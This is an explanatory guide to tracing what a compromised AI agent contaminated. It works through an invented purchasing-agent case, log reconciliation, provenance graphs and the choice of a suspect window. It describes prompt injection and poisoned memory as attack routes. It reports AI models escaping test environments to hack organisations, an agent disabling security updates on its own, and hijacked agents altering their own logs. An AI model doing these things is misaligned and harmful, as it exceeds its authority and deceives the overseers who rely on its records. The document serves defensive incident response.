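# The Blast Radius of a Compromised AI Agent: Finding Which Documents, Systems and Other Agents It Contaminated

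## What has to be estimated after an agent is compromised

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, during which it may read mail, open tickets, edit records or send messages in other systems. If an attacker gains control of an agent, or the agent does things its operator never authorised, the operator can sometimes stop it quickly. The operator then has to work out which of the agent's documents, messages and changes are bad, who has used them since, and when the problem began. Security staff often call the answer the "blast radius" of the incident. It is usually an estimate, because agents produce work faster than people check it, and other programs may build on that work before anyone knows there is a problem.

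*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies acknowledged in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. Because even the number of incidents was uncertain, it was harder still to compile a full list of what each one had touched.

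### What an agent is made of, and how it goes wrong

Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text from the text it is given. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. The other parts of the agent surround the model. The operator writes *instructions*, which set the job and its limits. *Tools* are the functions through which the model acts, such as sending an email or querying a database, and each comes with permissions. *Memory* holds notes that the agent writes for later use. A *retrieval store* is a collection of documents that the agent can search and often shares with other agents. At each step, the software assembles a *context* from the instructions, the current request, some notes from memory, some passages from the store, and the latest reply from a tool.

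An agent's context is its weak point because instructions from the operator and material from strangers arrive there as the same kind of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand describe a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

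An injection may do its damage within one task and leave the context when the task ends. Poisoned memory lasts longer. If an injected email gets the agent to save a false note, such as a new bank account for a supplier, the agent will read that note on later days, when the email is no longer in its context. A poisoned document in a shared retrieval store has a wider effect, because every agent that searches the store may retrieve it.

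Stolen credentials are a different case, because the agent itself may be behaving normally. Agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. The thief can then act under the agent's name, and those actions appear in the records of the payment system or the mail server, while the agent's own log may show nothing unusual.

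An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved. In another of the Directorate's examples, an agent that has to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. The escapes of summer 2026 are also cases of this, including the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A *compromised agent* is one that an attacker steered for some period, or that went outside what its operator authorised. For tracing purposes, anything a thief did with the agent's keys counts as the agent's own action. The agent's *output* is anything it wrote, sent or changed, including documents, messages, database rows, settings and entries in its own memory. Responders who search only the sent mail will miss a false note in memory that led the agent to send it.

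### A purchasing agent, stopped on day 30

The Directorate and its partners describe a company that lets an agent handle procurement. The company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when the agent goes live. Other agents come to rely on its work. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's privileges, so the attacker can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because every entry carries a trusted identity, so the company detects the compromise late and only then starts estimating what was affected.

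In an invented example, a company runs a purchasing agent that produces 40 items a day: summaries of supplier offers for the buying staff, tickets, and messages to two other agents. The operator discovers that something is wrong and stops the agent at the end of day 30. The earliest provably bad output is a summary from day 18, which gives a false bank account for a supplier. A snapshot (saved copy) of the agent's memory from the end of day 12 is clean.

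The agent produced 720 items between the snapshot and the stop, including 200 from days 13 to 17, a period with no evidence of whether the agent was sound or compromised. The *last known clean point* is the latest moment for which there is positive evidence that the agent was sound, which here is the end of day 12. Even then, a clean memory does not rule out a stolen key. The *window* is the period whose outputs the operator treats as suspect, and deciding when it starts is a separate problem.

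### Reach, exposure and contamination

People use "blast radius" in two senses. Before an incident, it usually means what an agent could damage if it went wrong, which an engineer can determine from its permissions. After an incident, it means what the agent actually damaged. Trent (2026), in *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World*, uses it in the second sense, as something a person works out between reading the alert and isolating the machine.

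The earlier sense is better called *reach*, meaning everything that the agent's permissions allowed it to touch, whether or not it did. Organisations can establish reach in advance. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends doing so by cataloguing an AI system's keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and chains of trust between services, and mapping its data flows from end to end. The Directorate likewise treats an agent's privileges as directly determining the risk it can introduce. This advice is sound for deciding which permissions to remove, but reach can be off by orders of magnitude as a description of what happened in an incident.

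Suppose the purchasing agent could send its summaries to any of the company's 2,000 employees, so all 2,000 are within reach. The mail log shows that it has written to only 35 of them since day 12. Those 35 have had an *exposure*, meaning that they received an output from the window. Four of them copied the false bank account into payment orders. Those four orders show *contamination*, meaning that they contain bad content from the compromised agent or that someone changed them because of it. An announcement that the incident "affected 2,000 employees" would be wrong, because that figure counts everyone the agent had permission to write to.

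The evidence also gets harder to obtain at each stage. Permissions are in a configuration file, and exposure is in logs, if the logs exist. To establish contamination, somebody has to compare the content with a source that the agent could not have altered. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks organisations whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their files, or only report that they had found no evidence of tampering. For many exposed items, only the second will be possible for some time. It is better to record these items as unverified than to count them as clean because nobody has found anything yet.

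Reach is an upper limit only on what the agent did directly, and only if the permissions kept it out of everything else. An agent that finds and exploits a vulnerability gets into systems outside its recorded reach. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) gives this as one of three examples of harm in announcing new guidance on such incidents. The permissions on file may also be narrower than the real ones if an agent has gained extra access since the last review.

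Content can spread beyond the agent's reach even when every permission is enforced. If one of the two other agents copies the false account number from a message into a payments file, the contamination is now in a file that the purchasing agent could not open. Each step from an item to something made from it is a *hop*. The Directorate also notes that where agent A fully trusts agent B, a compromise of B can affect A. So the list of permissions limits the first hop, but later hops depend on who used the outputs and what they could do with them.

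### The October 2026 key practices

The guidance NSA was announcing, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is the US government's most detailed attempt so far to say how organisations should handle agents that act outside their instructions during testing. NSA wrote it with the national standards institute (NIST) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term the government now prefers for AI. The ten practices are voluntary and follow the course of an incident.

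| Stage | Key practices, in brief |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on what agents can do; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for activity that nobody expected; 4. Test the monitoring tools and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Gather evidence, keep it and analyse it; 6. Limit the harm and stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment holds, and reinforce it, before any agent restarts |
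| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected; 9. Inform the government; 10. Make information public |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, as the purchasing company does.

Several of the preparatory measures would make a later trace much easier, even if that is not their main purpose. Giving an agent only the access it needs limits what it can reach. A monitored gateway for network traffic can leave a record of outside contacts. The agencies also want organisations to map the places where an agent could leave something that persists and the channels it could use to communicate without authority. A search of ordinary outputs tends to miss both. They list clean recovery baselines as established good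 practice, and the day-12 snapshot could serve as part of one. They also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Such reports could be useful because an unpaid supplier may well be the first to notice a false bank account.

According to Johnson's account of the guidance, senior executives should be involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should hear the relevant risks before deciding. They can hardly weigh a restart without an estimate of what the agent has contaminated. Johnson also reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress that month that leading companies did almost exactly this because of the volume of data. A responder may therefore have to work through enormous logs that no person has read.

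NIST, NSA and CISA define an *SI control incident* narrowly, as one or more agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. In a footnote, the agencies explain that actions resulting from a prompt injection, or from a backdoor deliberately built into the model, are instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. By the same logic, the definition excludes actions that result from a false note an attacker put in the agent's memory, and actions taken by a thief with a stolen key. Of the routes to compromise described above, only the agent's own unauthorised action clearly qualifies.

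NSA's press release defines control incidents more loosely than the guidance does, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. A prompt-injected agent would fit that definition. Anyone classifying an incident should use the guidance's definition, which is reasonable because a model that oversteps unprompted calls for different remedies from one that an attacker has tricked. The workshop slides in NIST's *AI Incident Management* had already made a similar division, with attacks on AI in one workstream and misuse and malfunction in another.

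The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among possible control incidents, so the definition may apply if the purchasing company's agent redirected payments of its own accord, but it does not apply if the agent followed instructions in a supplier's email. On the evening of day 30 the company probably does not know which happened. It needs to find the false account numbers in either case, and it cannot wait for the classification before it starts. The cause becomes important in the *backward trace*, which follows a bad output to its source and from there to others exposed to the same source, because a malicious email may have gone to other agents too.

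None of the ten titles is about choosing a window or drawing a boundary around the affected items. This work fits best under the analysis of evidence in practice 5, and practice 8 depends on it, because nobody can coordinate with affected parties without knowing who they are. The general standard on which the agencies build, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), deliberately gives little procedure. NIST explains that the details of response change so often, and vary so much between technologies and organisations, that a single static publication can no longer keep up. As of November, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists an update of the standard, evidence collection, and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers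 and users as future work.

### Two ways to draw the boundary wrongly

*Under-scoping* leaves contaminated items outside the boundary. In the purchasing case, a bad summary from day 15 could stay in circulation, and the company could keep paying the wrong account. Missing an item that can restart the compromise, such as a memory entry or a second stolen key, is worse. A similar problem occurs in ordinary computer intrusions. Security Magazine, summarising a joint government advisory, lists hasty password resets among common mistakes, because the intruder probably holds several credentials and the reset covers only some of them.

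*Over-scoping* puts uncontaminated items inside the boundary. If a person needs 15 minutes to check one item, adding days 13 to 17 to the window adds 50 hours of work, which a company can bear. The burden grows steeply if the boundary also takes in everything the two other agents made from those items, or if managers switch off all three agents and go back to buying by hand. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) says that an organisation that fails to grasp the scope of an incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Wholesale deletion can also destroy the records that a trace depends on.

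A company that draws the boundary of the contamination too wide finds out as it checks, because item after item turns out to be uncontaminated, but one that draws it too narrow may not find out until an outsider complains. Experience will therefore tend to push organisations towards boundaries that are too narrow, unless they deliberately sample what they left out.

Different kinds of output can also have different boundaries. Saul suggests preparing a decision tree for containment that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause. For the purchasing agent, holding back a message that triggers a payment delays one supplier, whereas letting a bad one through may lose the money for good, so a long window makes sense for these messages. A summary that nobody acted on can be checked later.

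### Three older kinds of tracing

Other fields have long had to find the things and people affected by a known fault. In a product recall, a manufacturer uses production and shipping records to find every *lot* (a batch made under the same conditions) that may share the defect, and then the customers who received one. This is a *forward trace*, which follows outputs to whatever used them. For the purchasing agent, a lot might be one day's work.

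In contact tracing, health workers identify the people an infected person met while infectious, then do the same for any of those contacts who turn out to be infected. The two other agents are like these contacts because each received messages and may have passed something on.

Data *lineage* is a record of what each piece of data was derived from and how. If a company's databases keep this record, the operator can look up every figure computed from a bad row instead of guessing from dates and file names.

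## Securing the records and listing what the agent produced

On the evening of day 30, the purchasing company has a stopped agent and 720 suspect items. It needs to list each item with its time and recipient, which takes five steps: save whatever a shutdown or clean-up would destroy; list every identity the agent used; list every place it could write to; collect each place's records of what the agent wrote, sent or changed; and compare the agent's own log with the logs of the systems that received its work. It is most important that saving comes first, because staff can easily delete the evidence while trying to stop the damage.

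### Saving what a shutdown destroys

An agent's working context usually disappears when its process ends. The version 0.1 playbook from AI Investigations (2026), a little-known site, therefore puts the live session first among the things to preserve. If responders can suspend the agent instead of killing it, they should capture the screen and export the session before doing anything else. If they must accept losing the session, they should record the exact time and who made the decision.

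The context mostly concerns the latest task, so on day 30 it may contain little about the bad summary from day 18. For older runs, the company depends on what the software saved, such as prompts, responses, memory notes and the documents in the retrieval store. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, including the state of the database behind the retrieval store. It also stresses keeping the model's raw outputs, because a model will generally not produce exactly the same text twice from the same input, so the company cannot rely on rerunning day 18 to find out what the agent wrote.

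The same framework lists resetting memory and purging conversation history as quick ways to contain an agent that has memory. These steps are sensible, but they destroy evidence if taken before the records are copied. With a copy of the agent's memory from day 30, the purchasing company can compare it with the clean snapshot from day 12 and see which notes were added, changed or removed. The comparison won't show a note that the agent wrote on day 14 and deleted on day 17.

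Many organisations have no instructions for any of this. In *When the AI lies to its own logs*, Fortuna (2026) argues that traditional playbooks rarely define what to preserve from an agent's memory, retrieval context or chains of tool calls. In May 2026, NIST was still asking workshop participants whether existing incident guidance was sufficient.

AI Investigations recommends computing a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) of every copied file and keeping the copies in write-once or access-controlled storage. The hash makes later changes to a copy detectable, but it cannot show whether somebody altered the original before it was copied. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used for forensic analysis, and a hijacked agent's logs may well contain the text that hijacked it, so an AI system that summarises those logs should run in isolation, with no means of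 sending or changing anything.

### Listing identities and places to write

An agent rarely acts under a single name. The purchasing agent might have a mail account, a key for the ticket system and a token for messaging the two other agents. The search can start with the catalogue of keys, service accounts and delegation tokens that Saul recommends, but that covers only what the operator knew about. AI Investigations adds a search for anything the agent may have set up itself, including new accounts and keys, scheduled tasks, sub-agents that are still running, cloud deployments, and webhooks (automatic messages from one system to another when something happens). Several of these can keep producing output after the agent has stopped.

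Sign-in logs are a good check on this list, because searching them for the agent's network address may reveal credentials that nobody remembers issuing. Responders should disable suspicious accounts and leave deletion for later, since deleting an account can also remove its mailbox or history.

For each identity, the company then lists every place where the agent could create, send or change something. Files the agent could only read are left out because it could not have contaminated them. The purchasing agent's list includes outgoing mail, tickets and messages to other agents, which together make up the 720 items. It also includes memory, settings and any shared folders, whose entries the company has to count separately.

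The company next asks whoever runs each of these systems for all write, send and change events under the listed identities. Searching by creation date is a common mistake, because it would miss a ticket that the agent created on day 5 and edited on day 20, which belongs on the list. Exporting events from before day 12 as well takes little extra work, and the company may need them if it later doubts the snapshot.

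### What an agent trace records

An agent trace is the set of records that an agent's run leaves behind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages between agents, and final responses. A trace that is useful for scoping would have an entry like this one for the bad summary of day 18:

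| Field | Value | What it lets a responder do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run identifier | run 18-0412 | Find everything else from the same run |
| Identity | purchasing agent, own mail account | Separate its work from that of other programs |
| Action | send email | Tell a delivered item from a draft |
| Source of each argument | supplier name: ticket 5120; bank account: not recorded | Trace a bad value backward |
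| Item and version | summary 697, version 1 | Tell the original from later edits |
| Time | day 18, 09:42:07 UTC | Place the item inside or outside the window |
| Recipient | one buyer's mailbox | Start the forward trace |

An *argument* is a value that the agent passes to a tool, such as an address or an account number. This entry omits the most important source, which is where the agent got the account number. The agent may have taken it from an email that morning or from a note it had saved days earlier, so the company cannot tell from this entry when the compromise began.

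Gaps like this are likely even in well-run companies. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, describes each operation, such as a tool call, in a record called a *span*. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation the span belongs to, but software has to fill them in only where they are available or applicable.

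The content is harder to obtain. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording tool-call arguments, tool-call results and retrieved documents opt-in, and says software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. This is reasonable, because the text is often large and sensitive, and privacy rules may restrict who can see it. But an email's recipient is normally an argument of the mail tool, so with the default settings the purchasing company might know that the agent called that tool at 09:42 without knowing whom it wrote to or what it wrote. The tool-call conventions also have no dedicated field for the source of each argument, so even a company that enables every option has to add that itself.

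For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. This is probably the best compromise for scoping, provided the content is kept as long as the spans that point to it.

Traces from several agents are also hard to merge because the conventions for naming their fields are still changing. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, notes that version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's core conventions moved the AI definitions to a separate repository, where their status is still "Development". OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software to keep using the older version of the conventions by default. Two agents in the same company may therefore log the same event under different field names, and a search for one name will miss events logged under the other.

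### Comparing the agent's log with the receivers' logs

The agent's own log is only one record of what it did. The mail server, the ticket system and the other agents keep separate logs, and CoSAI recommends using such external logs to reconstruct an incident. Microsoft (2026) has published a playbook for investigating its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services, whose logs capture who started an interaction, when, and which resources it involved. Those facts can help a great deal in establishing exposure, but not contamination.

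Responders match the two sets of entries by item identifier, or by recipient, approximate time and a hash of the text if the identifiers are missing. Suppose the purchasing agent's log has 708 entries for days 13 to 30 and the receiving systems have 716, of which 704 match:

| Where the entry appears | Items | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both logs | 704 | Normal delivery |
| Agent's log only | 4 | The server rejected the item; the agent logged an action it never completed; the receiver's log has a gap |
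| Receiver's log only | 12 | A thief used the key; a sub-agent or another program used the account; someone removed the agent's entry |

The total is 720 items, and all of them stay on the list for now. The 12 that appear only in the receivers' logs deserve attention first, since a company that relied on the agent's log would have missed them. If the two logs disagree about what an item contained, the receiver's version is usually the better evidence, as long as the agent could not have changed it.

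Even if the two logs match perfectly, the list may be incomplete, because both may have missed the same event. Daily totals provide a rough check. If the agent normally produces 40 items a day and both logs show 25 for day 21, someone should find out whether the agent was less busy that day or the logging was down.

### What a provenance graph adds

The reconciled list contains the agent's outputs, but it does not connect them to what went into them or to what other people made from them. A *provenance graph* adds those connections. The standard vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of any item with three types of thing:

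- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email, a file or a database row.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

In the purchasing example, the supplier's email is an entity. The run on day 18 is an activity that used the email and generated summary 697, and the purchasing agent is the agent responsible for that run. An employee then carried out another activity, which used the summary and generated a payment order. A responder can follow the links from the summary forward to the order or backward to the email.

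Under W3C's phrase "some fixed aspects", a summary can be one entity before an edit and another after it. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which can be one entity before the trip and another afterward. If the graph records both versions of a summary as one entity, a responder cannot tell whether a buyer read the version with the false account number or a corrected one.

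Even when the links show that an activity used one entity and generated another, the second did not necessarily derive from the first. W3C's example is a painter who mixes paint and never puts it on the canvas. An agent may similarly retrieve ten documents and base its answer on only two. A chain of use and generation therefore identifies items that *could* be contaminated, and somebody still has to examine them.

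*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model so that the graph records tool calls, model calls, prompts and responses separately. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, an AI agent examines simulation results and decides how to print the next one. Each decision feeds into later ones, so an early mistake can spread through the whole part. The paper lists queries the graph should support, including which downstream outputs a particular agent interaction affected, which is almost exactly what a company needs to know after a compromise.

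The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The software captures only the tools that developers mark and the model calls they wrap, so anything they leave out is missing from the graph. For each agent, the first version records only an identifier and a name. If the purchasing company had changed the agent's settings on day 15, such a graph would not show which outputs came before the change.

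### What researchers can and cannot yet trace

The survey by Wang and colleagues is the broadest available account of progress in such methods. They began with 15 well-known works, followed citations in both directions and ended with 71: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. They describe the review as curated rather than exhaustive and had no independent second coder, so its findings about gaps apply to these works and may not hold for every commercial product.

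Their central distinction is between what *influenced* an output and what *supports* it. A false note in memory can cause an agent to send a payment message even though the note gives no valid reason for it. An agent can also cite a document that supports its output but that it did not use. Much of the research on citations concerns support, because the aim is to check whether an answer is justified. A responder looking for contamination needs to trace influence first. If the company traced only the sources that justify each summary, it could overlook the poisoned note.

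The survey by Wang and colleagues also classifies links by how they were obtained. A link is *instrumented* if the software running the agent recorded it, *inferred* if a person or model judged afterwards that it existed, and *declared* if the agent reported it. Declared links are the weakest because an agent's explanation of why it chose an account number, for example, is another of its outputs, and a compromised agent's explanation is even less reliable.

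A log can record that a document was in the context when the agent wrote a summary, but even a more detailed log can't show whether the document changed the summary. Finding that out requires rerunning the step without the document or tracking the flow of information through the run (a later section covers how to judge influence inside a model's context). For agents that an auditor may have to examine, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step, rather than every token, and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on careful human annotation. This seems right for scoping too, although replay will be of limited use if the company did not save the original inputs.

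They report three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several of its uses, such as verification, audit and recovery.
- None of the benchmarks in their catalogue, which has 25 entries, tests the complete chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory to final answers, outside changes and recovery.
- Published descriptions of these systems say little about protecting traces from alteration.

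The last gap is the most worrying for an investigation. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logs from *tamper-evident* records, which show later changes, and *attested* records, which carry a stronger guarantee of their origin. They found no mention of tamper evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of observability and provenance systems they reviewed. Some of the systems may have such protection anyway, but a company should not assume so.

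### How records fail, and how each failure shows

**Expired logs.** A log that has expired can look like a quiet period. The usual sign is that entries stop abruptly at a particular date while older tickets or documents from the same account still exist. In Microsoft 365, retention depends on the type of record and on the licence of the user whose action created it. Microsoft gives these figures for its Purview audit logs:

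| Audit records | Retention |
| --- | --- |
| Email, SharePoint, OneDrive and sign-in records of users with an E5 or equivalent licence | 1 year by default |
| Other activities, and all records of users without such a licence | 180 days by default |
| Records under a custom policy | From 7 days to 10 years, depending on licences |

An organisation should check which licence covers its agent's account, because staff may have a year of records while the agent has only 180 days. A custom policy overrides the default even when it is shorter. With a 7-day policy, the record of the bad summary from day 18 would be gone by day 30. With a 30-day policy, records from day 13 would last until about day 43. To keep them longer, the company would have to export them, because a change to the policy does not apply to records already in the system.

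When several agents use one service account, the receiving system records only the account, not which agent used it. Entries made while the purchasing agent was idle, or simultaneous sessions from different machines, suggest that the account is shared. Network addresses, session identifiers and run identifiers may separate the agents' work. If they do not, the company has to treat everything from the account as suspect, which could mean checking thousands of unaffected items.

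**Sub-agents without their own identity.** An agent may start other agents to do parts of its job. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a development ticket from the open-source web publishing project, describes a trace tag that is identical for a parent agent and its sub-agents. Such a tag helps to group the records of a whole run, but by itself it cannot show which agent did what. A typical sign of this problem is one agent that seems to do two things at once. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, tells customers to give each agent in a multi-agent workflow a unique name. W3C's model can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another. OpenTelemetry's agent fields identify which software ran but not who authorised it, as TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out.

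If emails seem to arrive before the agent sent them, the two systems' clocks probably don't match. Responders can easily measure the difference by comparing the times on matched entries. A constant difference of exactly one or two hours usually means that the systems use different time zones, while a growing difference suggests that a clock is drifting. Responders should convert all times to one standard and keep the original values. An error of even a few minutes can put an item near the edge of the window on the wrong side of the clean snapshot.

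Bad content can also spread through channels that nobody logs. The four employees who put the false account number into payment orders copied it by hand. The mail log shows that they received the summary, and the payment system shows the orders, but no record connects the orders to the summary or the agent. Searching every system for the account number will find these orders and any other places where people copied it exactly. It won't find bad content that has no distinctive string, such as a misleading recommendation to choose one supplier over another.

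If the agent had permission to write to its own log folder, an attacker who controlled it could alter the logs. Altered transcripts were a problem in the July 2026 incident. Missing sequence numbers, files modified long after their last entry, and items that appear only in a receiver's log can all be signs of tampering, but crashes and faulty software can also cause them. The best protection is to send each entry immediately to a separate system where the agent can add records but cannot edit or delete them. A hijacked agent can still send false entries to that system.

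## Choosing the window of suspect outputs

The purchasing company's list has 720 items because it starts on day 13, the day after the clean snapshot. A list that started on day 18, with the first bad summary, would have only 520. The company doesn't know yet when the compromise began, but it has to pick a start date now because staff will check, hold back and trace only what is on the list.

### Four possible starts

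| Start of the window | Purchasing example | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time of the alert | End of day 30, no items | Easy to establish | Leaves out everything that led to the alert |
| First known bad output | Day 18, 520 items | Rests on proven harm | Moves back whenever someone finds an older one |
| Entry of the malicious input | Not yet known | Nothing the agent wrote earlier can come from that input | There may be an earlier input, or a stolen key and no input at all |
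| Last known clean point | Day 13, 720 items | Covers the whole period without evidence | May lie far back or rest on a weak test |

The time of the alert matters for stopping the agent, but it is useless here as the start of the window because the operator noticed the problem and stopped the agent on the same evening.

The compromise began no later than the first known bad output, but people easily mistake that time for the earliest it could have begun. If staff have checked three old summaries and found one bad, they still know very little about the outputs from the day before the bad one.

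The best start for the window is the moment the agent first read the malicious input, if the company can find it. An email that the agent read at 11:00 cannot have affected what it wrote at 10:00. The agent may read a text weeks after it arrives, if the text sits in a retrieval store until a search returns it. The company also has to be fairly sure that no earlier copy exists. In the purchasing case, the trace entry for day 18 does not record where the account number came from, so the company cannot apply this rule yet.

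To establish the last known clean point, the company needs a check that would have detected the compromise, not just a week without alerts. Each route into the agent has its own clean point: the day-12 snapshot for poisoned memory, the day the company installed that version of the model for a backdoor, and the day it last replaced the key for a stolen key, since nobody can steal a key before it exists. Until the company has ruled out a stolen key, it should search for actions under that key back to the last replacement, even if that was well before day 13.

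### What an early start costs

Starting the window too late leaves compromised outputs unchecked with no sign that they were missed, while starting it too early only adds checking time, which the company can calculate. Suppose the compromise is equally likely to have begun at the start of any day from day 13 to day 18, and 20% of a compromised agent's outputs contain damage that a checker can see. At 15 minutes per item, one day's output takes 10 hours to check.

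| Start of window | Items | Chance that the compromise began earlier | Hours of checking per damaged item found on the added day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 18 | 520 | 83% | |
| Day 17 | 560 | 67% | 1.5 |
| Day 16 | 600 | 50% | 1.9 |
| Day 15 | 640 | 33% | 2.5 |
| Day 14 | 680 | 17% | 3.8 |
| Day 13 | 720 | 0%, if the snapshot is right | 7.5 |

The last column shows the hours needed to find each damaged item. The agent was already compromised on day 17 in five of the six cases, so the company can expect 40 × 0.2 × 5/6, or about 6.7, damaged items from that day. Finding them takes 10 hours, or about 1.5 hours each. The agent was compromised on day 13 in only one of the six cases, so each damaged item from that day takes five times as long to find, or 7.5 hours. Over all five days, the company would spend 50 hours and expect to find 20 damaged items. One payment to a false account could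 easily cost more than 7.5 hours of wages, so the company should start at day 13. For the same reason, the last known clean point is a good default in general, since going back that far usually adds a modest amount of work and stopping short may lead to a large loss.

Starting at the clean point stops being a good default when that point is very old. With 100 uncertain days before the bad summary instead of five, the company would have 4,000 extra items to check and 1,000 hours of work, and on the oldest day it would spend about 126 hours for each damaged item it found. It can still search every item for the false account number, which takes a computer a few minutes. It can check messages that trigger payments by hand all the way back to the clean point, start later for summaries, and record whatever it leaves out as unverified. If the agent has never had a snapshot, the clean point is the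 day it went live, and some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

### From one clean-up to the next

US meat inspectors have a rule for choosing a window without knowing when contamination began. The Food Safety and Inspection Service, or FSIS (2013), typically defines a lot of ready-to-eat meat as everything a plant makes "from clean-up to clean-up" in its guideline on holding products until test results arrive. If one sausage tests positive for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*, the suspect lot includes everything made between the last complete cleaning before that sausage and the next one after it. *Listeria* mostly gets into food from the plant itself, so a plant will find it hard to show that the bacterium reached one batch but not another made on the same uncleaned equipment.

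Whoever wants a smaller lot has to justify it. A plant can do this by cleaning more often, and a beef grinder can do it by testing. FSIS gives the example of a grinder that takes a sample every 30 minutes, combines five samples into one test, and can then treat two and a half hours of production as a separate lot. An agent's operator could similarly justify a shorter window by taking a snapshot every night and having a person or program examine it.

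Whether a clean-up can mark the edge of the window depends on where the contamination is. FSIS does not accept clean-up to clean-up alone as a basis for separating lots of raw beef when the concern is *E. coli* O157:H7, because the meat is generally contaminated during slaughter, before it reaches the grinder. Cleaning the grinder on Monday night doesn't help if the plant keeps using the same contaminated delivery on Tuesday, so it makes more sense to define the lot by the supplier's batch. Similarly, restarting an agent and wiping its memory removes the bad content if it was in memory. If the content came from a document in a shared store, the agent will pick it up again on its next search, so the restart can't be used as a boundary for the suspect outputs.

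FSIS also warns about *rework*, leftover product that a plant mixes into a later day's production. Rework means the two lots are no longer independent, however well the plant cleaned in between. Likewise, if an agent reads yesterday's notes before starting today's job, the two days' outputs are not independent.

FSIS's older directive, *Recall of Meat and Poultry Products* (2010), advised firms that they have to define for themselves when the problem began and ended if the rule fails, for instance because the same raw material went into lots on other days. FSIS's current directive, *Managing Adulterated or Misbranded Meat, Poultry, and Egg Products*, includes "related records or lack thereof" among the factors that determine scope. A firm without records can hardly justify leaving anything out, and the same is true of an operator whose agent logs have expired.

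A 2024 recall shows how starting the window at the first known bad item can make it too narrow. Yu Shang Food, a South Carolina company, first recalled 4,589 pounds of ready-to-eat meat made from 21 to 27 October, according to the trade magazine Meat+Poultry, after a product made on 21 October tested positive for *Listeria*. Twelve days later, the recall covered 72,240 pounds. By then, according to FSIS's *Yu Shang Food, Inc. Recalls Ready-To-Eat Meat and Poultry Products* (2024), tests had also found the bacterium in the plant's environment, and investigators had linked the products to a cluster of illnesses. The new window had no set start date and covered every ready-to-eat product made before 28 October that was still within its shelf life, so shelf life limited how far back the recall went.

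### Two days before symptoms

Contact tracers have a similar problem, since people can pass on some infections before they feel ill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Operational Considerations for Adapting a Contact Tracing Program to Respond to the COVID-19 Pandemic* defined a contact as anyone who had contact with an infected person from two days before the illness began until the patient's isolation. For infected people without symptoms, the window began two days before the date of the positive sample. Symptoms correspond to the first visible damage from an agent, and the rule deliberately starts the window before the first known sign of infection.

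There was good reason to trace contacts from before symptoms began, though the exact number of days was less certain. *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset* (Hart, Maini and Thompson, 2021) used pairs of people in which one was known to have infected the other to infer how infectiousness changes over time, and found that it was high just before symptoms. *Digital contact tracing and network theory to stop the spread of COVID-19* cites an estimate that 44% of infections happen before the infecting person has symptoms (confidence interval 25% to 69%). Because the two-day figure was a statistical estimate, its researchers added a two-day margin and traced contacts from four days before symptoms.

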